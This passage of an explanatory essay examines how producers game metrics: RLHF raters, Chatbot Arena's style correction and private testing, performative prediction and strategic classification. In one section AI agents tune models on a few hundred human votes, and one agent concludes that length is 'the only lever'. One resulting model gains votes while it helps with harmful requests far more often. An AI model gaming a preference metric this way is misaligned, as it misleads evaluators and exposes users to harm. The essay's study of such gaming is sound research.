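In the model, checking raters well also takes many questions. The company does worse than it would if it could see each rater's effort, and with n check questions this loss shrinks only in proportion to 1 ÷ √(n log n). Going from 100 questions to 10,000 would reduce it about 14-fold. The loss falls more slowly than the error in ordinary statistical testing, which falls exponentially, because raters choose their effort with the test in mind.

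*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking whether raters agree with themselves instead of with an expert, so that honest raters aren't penalized for having different tastes. However, a rater who always picks the longer answer would easily pass this check.

Developers can also discard the ratings of inconsistent raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that this reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The ratings already existed, so the raters had no chance to adapt. They would start to adapt once they learned that inconsistency could lose them work. They might think harder, or adopt a simple rule and stick to it.

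Some workers hand the job to a language model. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a text classifier that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The estimate is now more than three years old and covers one task that suits language models unusually well, so it is weak evidence of how many people use them to compare answers today. The workers were also responding to a new tool rather than a new metric, since they had always had a reason to finish quickly.

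### Raters who want a particular outcome

A rater may care more about how the model turns out than about the pay. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two possible answers. The first rater values only one quality, say detail, and the second values only another, say caution.

| | Detail | Caution | Total value to the two raters |
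|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developer trains the model to give answer A. But the first rater can label other comparisons as if caution were a fault. This cancels out the second rater's preference for caution, so the developer sees only a demand for detail and trains the model to give answer B instead. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

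A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two existing methods of learning from raters with different preferences are not strategyproof, and that with one of them a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method can produce as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. The reason is a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose between the same two options.

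One compromise is to estimate how much each rater values each quality and take the median. If five raters give caution weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the mean is 4 and the median is 3. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 100, the mean rises to 22 but the median is still 3. Under some assumptions, a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks toward zero as each rater labels more comparisons.

Using the median reduces accuracy because it doesn't reflect how strongly the last rater feels. Even with unlimited labels and honest raters, the guaranteed limit on the loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many people. These proofs show what raters could do, but they don't establish how many try. Someone labeling thousands of comparisons for an hourly wage may not care which answer the model learns to give. The risk seems greater when a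 developer invites the public or interest groups to shape a model's views.

### Suppliers of text and tasks

Developers filter the text they train on, pay some publishers for licenses, and commission tasks for models to practice on. Each of these could change what people produce, but none of the rater studies above measured such a change, so the size of any effect is best treated as unknown.

Producers' incentives to adapt differ a great deal. A website has little reason to change in response to a quality filter if the developer takes its text without paying and never reveals the filter. A license that paid by the word would reward producing more text. People who write tasks to order have the strongest reason to adapt, because the buyer decides which tasks to accept. If a developer paid only for problems that its current model got wrong, suppliers could get paid for writing either harder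 problems or more ambiguous ones.

To measure the effect of licensing, researchers could compare publishers that signed agreements at different times with similar publishers that didn't sign. They would need to track how much each published, how long the articles were and how much of the text came from language models. They would also have to separate licensing from other motives, since a publisher that adds statistics to its pages may be hoping that AI answers will cite it. For commissioned tasks, a developer could use records it already holds to draw random samples of tasks delivered before and after it changed its acceptance rule, and have experts grade them.

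### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

The producers on Arena, the best-known AI leaderboard, are AI developers. Arena began as a university research project called Chatbot Arena and is now a company. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

A simple percentage of wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of scores that best explains all the votes at once. If the models' scores are R_A and R_B, then

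chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means that a model should win 64 percent of the time.

Comparing two answers can give stable results even as voters become harsher, which is an advantage over judging each answer separately. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The same voters became harsher over time. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

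These voters had probably grown used to better models. Arena's rules gave them no more reason to be harsh in 2024 than in 2023, so they were not adapting to a new reward. A developer who compared approval ratings from the two years would conclude that an unchanged model had got worse. Chen and colleagues showed how to correct for this by having people keep judging some unchanged models. When they used other models' votes to estimate the monthly drift and subtracted it, the average rise shrank from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

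### What the style correction changed

Voters tend to prefer long answers with plenty of formatting. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, published a second ranking that corrected for this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that it added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. It measured each one as a relative difference, which for length is

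(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

This makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one.

Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. Between two otherwise equal models, an advantage of one standard deviation in relative length raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 56 percent, equivalent to about 43 points in score. The correction subtracts that advantage and leaves each model with the score it would have if the answers had the same style.

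| Model | Original rank | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

LMSYS used the same votes for both rankings, so all of the difference between them comes from recounting. The corrected ranking may not be more accurate. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and LMSYS acknowledged that its method could not separate this from a preference for length.

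A larger adjustment in France also had an uncertain result. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured ability better. They also found that answers with more varied vocabulary won more often, after allowing for length and formatting. The four features LMSYS adjusts for don't include vocabulary, so a developer who could no longer gain from bold type might still gain from varying a model's word choice.

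### Did developers respond?

According to Huang and colleagues, the corrected ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. This change gave developers seeking a high rank less reason to train models to write long, heavily formatted answers. Testing whether developers responded would require comparing commercial models' answers to the same questions before and after that date, but that evidence is missing. Even with it, a shift to shorter answers would be hard to attribute to the ranking, because customers may also want shorter answers and companies pay for every word a model generates.

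Huang and colleagues ran an experiment that is a partial substitute, with AI agents doing the developers' work. Ten agents each trained a model from the same starting point, and people compared the results on a site like Arena. Each agent then received 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model, with the votes, and had three days to improve the model. The researchers compared the two rounds by measuring each model's score relative to a fixed assistant that NVIDIA had trained from the same starting point.

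Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, 172 points, and its median answer grew from 61 tokens (words or parts of words) to 508. Only five of the ten models wrote longer answers, though one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. One model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length, and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra kept its place after its answers shrank from 519 tokens to 305.

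The ratings already corrected for length, so longer answers alone do not explain the 172 points. An answer of 61 tokens may have been too short to be useful, in which case the agent fixed a real fault. But the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters while scoring lower on tests of ability, and its score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Across the ten models, the change in votes had almost no relationship to the change in test results.

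The experiment does not isolate the effect of the votes, because the agents also had three more days to work. The scoring rule also stayed the same between rounds, so the experiment shows what a producer can learn from a few hundred votes, not how producers respond to a new metric.

### Private testing before release

Developers can also raise a leaderboard score by choosing which model to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

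Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the models are identical. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other companies' models between them on the leaderboard. The table gives the expected inflation from luck alone when a developer tests identical models and keeps the highest score, assuming evenly matched opponents and no ties.

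| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The size of the advantage became the main dispute. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. Arena estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the table's 14, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

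Arena is right that new votes correct for luck. But private versions usually differ from one another, and new votes won't remove the advantage of choosing the one Arena's visitors like best. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps developers find their best model. That depends on how closely the visitors' tastes match those of the people who will use the model.

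Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena's leaderboard that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version to the site and tightened its rules.

Companies that test models on Arena also get data from it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's comparisons. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

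Both sides had a commercial interest. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena depends on the cooperation of the companies it ranks. When it raised $100 million in 2025, under the name LMArena, it said it would offer them feedback to improve their models. Arena (2026) has since announced an annualized run rate of $100 million. Radio stations likewise pay the company that rates them.

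### The current rules

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time, but Arena did neither. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test multiple unreleased versions, receive the results privately, and withdraw the versions. But once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or withhold the score.

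Arena did act on the problem of luck. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the votes come from anonymous testing, until enough people have voted on the released version. The final rule is broader than Arena's first proposal, which covered only developers who tested more than ten versions at once. But the proposal required 2,000 new votes, while the final rule sets no specific number.

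Arena requires developers who offer a model on its platform before public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. The April version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Arena had removed the sentence allowing this by October.

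Arena now changes some of its metrics faster than developers can be expected to train new models. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. One of its scores, steerability, measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that fixed nine of its ten mistakes could score 90 percent, while one that made a single mistake and didn't fix it could score zero. On September 30, Arena began counting every turn it could judge, so that models also got credit for getting something right the first time. Twelve days later it redefined another score, which had rewarded models for recovering from failed commands but not for avoiding them.

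Arena says it will publish past scores recalculated under the new definitions. Researchers could then separate the effect of the new definitions from later changes in the models. A developer who had trained a model to apologize and correct itself would have had less than four months to benefit from the old steerability score.

### Famous problems as a benchmark

Some metrics have no one in charge who could change the rules. AI companies use famous unsolved problems in mathematics as a benchmark, and a proof of one attracts attention whether or not anyone keeps a ranking. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to this practice in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and colleagues accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for understanding, which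 is what mathematicians really want.

This is Goodhart's law applied to proofs. A mathematician who spends years on a famous problem usually develops methods that others can use, so a solution has been a good sign of wider progress. A company that wants only the solution has less reason to explain its method or to work on obscure questions that would teach mathematicians more. The declaration gives experts' judgment and doesn't measure how companies choose problems. Researchers could test that judgment by comparing how often later papers use methods from AI proofs and from human proofs of equally famous problems.

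## Can a metric stay stable once producers adapt to it?

A metric can be stable in three senses: the scores stop moving, producers stop changing what they make, or the metric keeps tracking what it is supposed to measure. One can happen without the others. If two rival radio stations both buy a Voltair processor, their shares end up where they started, even though both have changed their broadcasts. Local television stations settled into saving their best programs for the sweeps. Their behavior was stable from year to year, but the ratings overstated their audience in ordinary weeks.

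A metric is valid if it still tracks what it is supposed to measure, so it has to change when that thing changes. If a tenth of radio's listeners leave, for example, a rating that stays the same is no longer valid.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Goodhart's law began as a remark about money. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been steadiest. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) described Britain's attempt to run a new system after 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

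At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated this in the better-known form, about measures that become targets. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that his remark was a throwaway line based on limited observation, not on a theory.

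Luck could explain part of what Goodhart saw. A bank that picks the measure with the best record is partly picking the luckiest one, and that measure will probably do worse later even if nobody reacts to the target. But luck alone would leave the chosen measures about as reliable as the others, and Goodhart remembers them breaking down most severely.

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more people use a statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. In Texarkana, for example, schools paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer measured what the children knew, and the lessons got worse too. Campbell thought the same tests could be good indicators when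 teachers aimed at general competence.

The economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) why past data can mislead policymakers. People make decisions based on the policy they expect, so a statistical model fitted under one policy may not predict their behavior under another. In one of his examples, households know that an income tax surcharge will end soon, so they have little reason to cut their spending as much as they would for a permanent tax. A model fitted to permanent tax changes would therefore predict too large a drop in spending.

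The three claims have different implications for radio. Goodhart's law predicts that ratings will become a worse guide to the audience once stations pursue them. Campbell's law adds that the programs will get worse. Lucas's critique implies that records from the years of the five-minute qualifier cannot by themselves show how stations will schedule commercials under a one-minute rule, but it doesn't imply that ratings will become useless. Lucas thought a forecaster could predict people's responses by modeling their aims, provided those people understood the new rule. Sweeting's simulation of how stations would respond to a music fee is a forecast of this kind.

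Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that all three ideas were originally specific, but that people have since stretched Goodhart's law so far that its meaning may be ambiguous.

### When does refitting settle down?

Many people who use a metric respond to adaptation by refitting it to new data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when repeated refitting stops changing the metric. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

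Suppose a video platform favors videos close to a benchmark length of θ minutes, and creators respond by making videos that average 10 + 0.5θ minutes. Each month the platform resets the benchmark to the latest average. Starting from 0, the benchmark moves to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and approaches 20. The gap to 20 halves with each reset, so the benchmark is within 1 percent of 20 after seven resets. At 20, creators average 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes, so the next reset changes nothing. The benchmark is then performatively stable, meaning that refitting it to the videos creators make in response gives the same benchmark.

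The outcome depends on how strongly creators respond.

| Average length of new videos | Successive benchmarks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 0, 10, 15, 17.5 | Approaches 20 |
| 10 − 0.5θ | 0, 10, 5, 7.5 | Approaches 6.7 |
| 10 − θ | 0, 10, 0, 10 | Alternates forever |
| 10 + 1.2θ | 0, 10, 22, 36.4 | Grows without limit |

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Write D(θ) for the data that rule θ produces. The data have sensitivity ε if, for any two rules θ and θ′,

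distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average amount that values must move to turn one set into the other. In the first row of the table, lengthening the benchmark by one minute makes each video half a minute longer, so ε is 0.5.

Refitting is certain to converge to a single stable rule if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here γ, the strong convexity of the error, is a lower bound on how sharply the error curves upward around the best rule. When γ is large, the best rule moves little as the data change. The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the rule or the data change. Each refit multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most εβ ÷ γ. For the squared error in the video example, γ and β are both 2, so the threshold for ε is 1. The first two rows of the table are below it and the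 last two are not.

Above the threshold, refitting may still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Some problems have no stable rule. For example, drivers might jam a road whenever a traffic app predicts it will be clear, and leave it clear whenever the app predicts a jam. If the app learns from the previous day's traffic, it will be wrong every day.

The theorem is hard to apply to a real platform because nobody knows ε in advance. A platform could estimate it from earlier refits. In the video example, the benchmark moved by 10 minutes, then 5, then 2.5, which implies a response of 0.5. But this works only if creators finish responding before each reset. The theorem also assumes that the same rule always produces the same data, whatever rules came before it.

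The theory describes how the data shift as a whole, regardless of why producers change. Dean and colleagues therefore distinguish it from models of individual users, and *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) draws a similar contrast with models built on what each person wants. This generality helps when producers' motives are unknown, but a measurer who wants to know which behavior to discourage needs more detail. Two neural networks with different internal settings can make identical predictions, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adjusts the theory by modeling the data as dependent on a network's predictions instead of its settings.

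### Stable but wrong

The calculation of the 20-minute benchmark doesn't include viewers' preferences. If viewers would be happiest with 12-minute videos, the platform will settle on videos that are eight minutes too long. The platform's error figures won't show this problem, because the benchmark will exactly equal the average video length.

A stable rule may not have the lowest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to a service that forecasts hit songs. Suppose half of all songs have a catchy chorus. Without forecasts, 70 percent of these become hits, compared with 30 percent of the others. Forecasts influence listeners, so the actual chance of a hit rises 2 percentage points for every 10 points a forecast is above 50 percent, and falls 2 points for every 10 it is below.

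The stable forecasts are 75 percent for catchy songs and 25 percent for the rest, and both match the actual hit rates. But the service would have a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, if it forecast 83 and 17 percent. Catchy songs would then become hits 77 percent of the time, so the forecasts would be overconfident, but they would make the results easier to predict. If the service refitted its forecasts to those results, they would move back toward 75 and 25 percent.

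Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable rule is close to the rule with the lowest error when sensitivity is low and the error is strongly convex. This is reassuring for a measurer who only wants accurate predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that video lengths under the stable rule will be close to those viewers would prefer.

A measurer can also make a rule stable but less accurate. Suppose the platform in the last row of the table sets the benchmark to half the average length. The benchmark then settles at 12.5 minutes, but creators make 25-minute videos.

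### Relying less on what producers can change

Strategic classification adds the producers' motives. A producer whose content naturally has a feature value of x can change it to x′, and chooses x′ to maximize

score for x′ − cost of changing x to x′

In the simplest case, producers' adaptation raises the score but not the underlying quality. The measurer can subtract any inflation that all producers share, but some producers are better at gaming the metric than others, so a high score may reflect either quality or skill at gaming.

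Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, argue that the measurer should respond by giving the feature less weight than the data seem to justify. In their model,

observed value = natural value + weight × gaming ability

The measurer wants to estimate the natural value. A higher weight on the feature makes better use of the data but also encourages more gaming. The next table shows this tradeoff when natural values and gaming abilities are unrelated and vary equally. If the measurer ignored the feature, the error would be 1.

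| Rule | Weight | Error because gaming obscures quality | Error from using the wrong weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gaming | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Refit until stable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Commit to a lower weight | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

A measurer who doesn't expect gaming does no better than one who ignores the feature. Refitting removes most of the error. Lowering the feature's weight a little further reduces the error again because producers game it less, and the improvement in the data is greater than the loss from underusing the data.

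Keeping to the lower weight is hard. Once the measurer sets it at 0.59, a new analysis of the cleaner data will indicate a weight of 0.74. A measurer who adopts that weight will encourage more gaming and drift back to 0.68. Competition also tempts measurers to raise the weight. As Frankel and Kartik point out, one bank among many that deliberately underuses credit records puts itself at a disadvantage, because borrowers won't change their behavior for one bank. A dominant measurer such as Nielsen or Google can more easily keep a low weight.

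The improvement in this example is only about 9 percent of the remaining error. Frankel and Kartik present their model as a qualitative argument, not a description of any particular market. They count only accuracy, so the case for a lower weight is stronger if gaming wastes producers' time and weaker if it leads them to make better content.

### Testing a manipulation-resistant score

A measurer has to know which features are easy to change in order to decide which weights to lower. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured this in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Their app recorded how people used their phones, much like the apps that lenders there use to decide who gets a loan.

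In some weeks the researchers paid nothing, to see how people normally used their phones. In other weeks they paid a randomly chosen amount for one kind of behavior, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. Texts were far easier to change than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. They used these results to estimate how difficult each kind of change was for people.

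They then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. A standard rule used the weights that best predicted income from normal phone use. The manipulation-resistant rule used weights that also accounted for how people would respond. Its penalty for each outgoing text was about 0.1 cents instead of 0.4, but its reward for an outgoing call was almost the same. Some participants saw the formula and others did not. The researchers repeated this with intelligence and overall phone activity, and the table gives the average prediction error in dollars for all three.

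| | Standard rule | Manipulation-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Formula shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Showing people the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23 percent. When people could see the formula, the resistant rule's error was 13 percent lower than the standard rule's. It was still 8 percent higher than the standard rule's error when the formula was secret, so secrecy still helped a little.

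Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of companies that chose different rules. But the rules were poor predictors to begin with. Phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in people's incomes, and the average error was about as large as the average payment. The comparison in which participants were shown the formula also used fewer than 500 weekly records, and participants had only a week to respond to each challenge. People who depend on a score to make a living would have longer to find easier tricks. To allow for this, the researchers held focus groups to find the best tricks and discussed ways of changing phone behavior with everyone at enrollment.

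A measurer that can't run such an experiment could ask people who know the field. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The respondents underestimated how hard the behaviors were to change, but their estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty. Before adopting a new rule, a ratings company could ask programmers which changes they would find easiest.

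### When adaptation is improvement

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) argue in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that some of the effort people put into raising a score is what the measurer wants, whereas Frankel and Kartik treat all adaptation as gaming. A student can raise a test score by cheating or by learning the subject. A restaurant can get better reviews by paying for them or by cooking better food. A score that no behavior could affect would be impossible to game, but it would also give people no reason to improve.

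In their model, a producer divides a limited amount of effort among several activities, each of which raises one or more features. The measurer sees only the features. Suppose an hour of studying raises a student's test and homework scores by 2 points each, an hour of cheating raises the test score by 3, and an hour of copying answers raises the homework score by 3. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating earns 3 points an hour and studying earns 2. If the test and homework count equally, studying still earns 2, but cheating and copying earn 1.5 each. Studying is the best strategy as long as each score counts for more than a third of the grade.

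Combining scores does not always work. If cheating added 5 points an hour to one score and copying added 5 points an hour to the other, a student could spend half an hour on each and raise both scores by 2.5, more than an hour of studying would. No grade based on these two scores that rewards improvement in either could make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in general, a measurer can encourage the desired effort if and only if producers can't do better on the measured features by shifting that effort to other activities. When the measurer can encourage it, a weighted sum of the features is enough.

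Their result depends on knowing how each kind of effort affects each feature, which is hard to know for a radio station or a video. It still suggests that asking whether producers' changes help the audience is more useful than asking whether producers have changed. Listeners may have benefited when radio stations cut weak jokes and long announcements, but moving a commercial break across the quarter-hour left the same commercials interrupting the same music.

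### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Cost | How producers can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Signals that are expensive to fake | Good producers have to pay too | Buy the signal once the reward is large enough |
| Passive measurement | Equipment and loss of privacy | Change the behavior or signal that the device detects |
| Composite scores | More data and disputes over weights | Work on the cheapest component |
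| Hidden rules | Producers can't plan or challenge errors | Copy the winners and run their own tests |
| Rotating rules | Scores from different periods aren't comparable | Wait, or use tricks that work under most rules |
| Random audits | Inspectors and enforceable penalties | Hide evidence or stay just within the rules |
| Human review | Time, money and inconsistent judgments | Appeal to the reviewers' tastes |

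An expensive signal is useful only if it costs good producers less than bad ones. Suppose selection is worth $100, and a signal costs good producers $80 and bad ones $120. Only the good producers will buy it, so the signal identifies them, although they keep just $20 of the benefit. If selection becomes worth $150, everyone buys the signal and it no longer separates good producers from bad. Metrics therefore need more expensive signals as the stakes rise. In some of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, manipulation improved predictions, because the people the measurer wanted to find could manipulate most easily. Buying a Voltair, by contrast, showed only that a station was willing to pay $15,000.

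Passive measurement prevents memory errors and makes it harder to lie about behavior, but it doesn't remove the incentive to change that behavior. The Kenyan app collected data automatically, and people still sent more texts when the researchers paid them to. A radio station can likewise make its code easier for a Portable People Meter to detect.

Composite scores work best when real improvement raises several components together and each trick raises only one. Adding components at random can make a score worse. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport ownership by 16 percent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. They also cite evidence that adding indicators of poverty can make aid less accurately targeted when corrupt officials apply the rules, because more indicators are harder to verify.

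Secrecy slows gaming but is unlikely to prevent it. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that the decisions themselves leak information, and that secrecy gives insiders an advantage. Students in the search competitions never saw the formula but learned what ranked well by copying winners. Hidden rules can also discourage useful effort, since a producer who doesn't know what the measurer values can't work toward it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who don't fully know the scoring rule or how its features affect one another. Secrecy also makes it harder for the measurer to predict how producers will adapt. Lucas argued that nobody can reliably forecast how people will respond to unannounced changes, and concluded that policymakers who want such forecasts must take the public "into their confidence".

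A measurer can keep changing its rule so that producers don't have time to exploit each version, but Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that such periodic refitting can perform poorly, converge slowly or never converge. Refitting is especially weak when feedback takes years, because the measurer learns about a trick long after producers have profited from it. Frequent changes also discourage long-term investment, and Nielsen's successive changes to the PPM qualifier may have this effect.

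Random audits let a measurer check a few producers carefully instead of checking everyone badly. If a trick earns a producer $10,000 and an audit has a 5 percent chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed $200,000 to make the trick unprofitable on average. A small producer may not be able to pay that much, and a banned producer may return under another name. Audits also work better against offenses such as bribing panelists than against legal adjustments such as moving a commercial break.

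Human reviewers can notice problems that no formula includes, such as a video that repeats itself to reach ten minutes, but they are slow. If a platform receives a million videos a day, reviewing 1 percent of them for five minutes each takes 833 hours a day. Reviewers also have their own incentives, as do the people who rate AI answers.

Reviewers could instead check whether the metric is still valid by having people carefully judge a random sample of content and comparing their judgments with the scores. If the results never affect any producer's pay or exposure, producers have little reason to game them. Google had a similar check in its data on blocked sites until it began using that data for ranking. A growing gap between scores and judgments would show that the metric was becoming less valid, even if the scores and producers' behavior had stopped changing.

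The measurer may not want to find such a gap. Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target often want to show they have met it, and may overlook manipulation to claim success. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator, not the contractors or the schools that hired them, discovered that students were being taught test answers.
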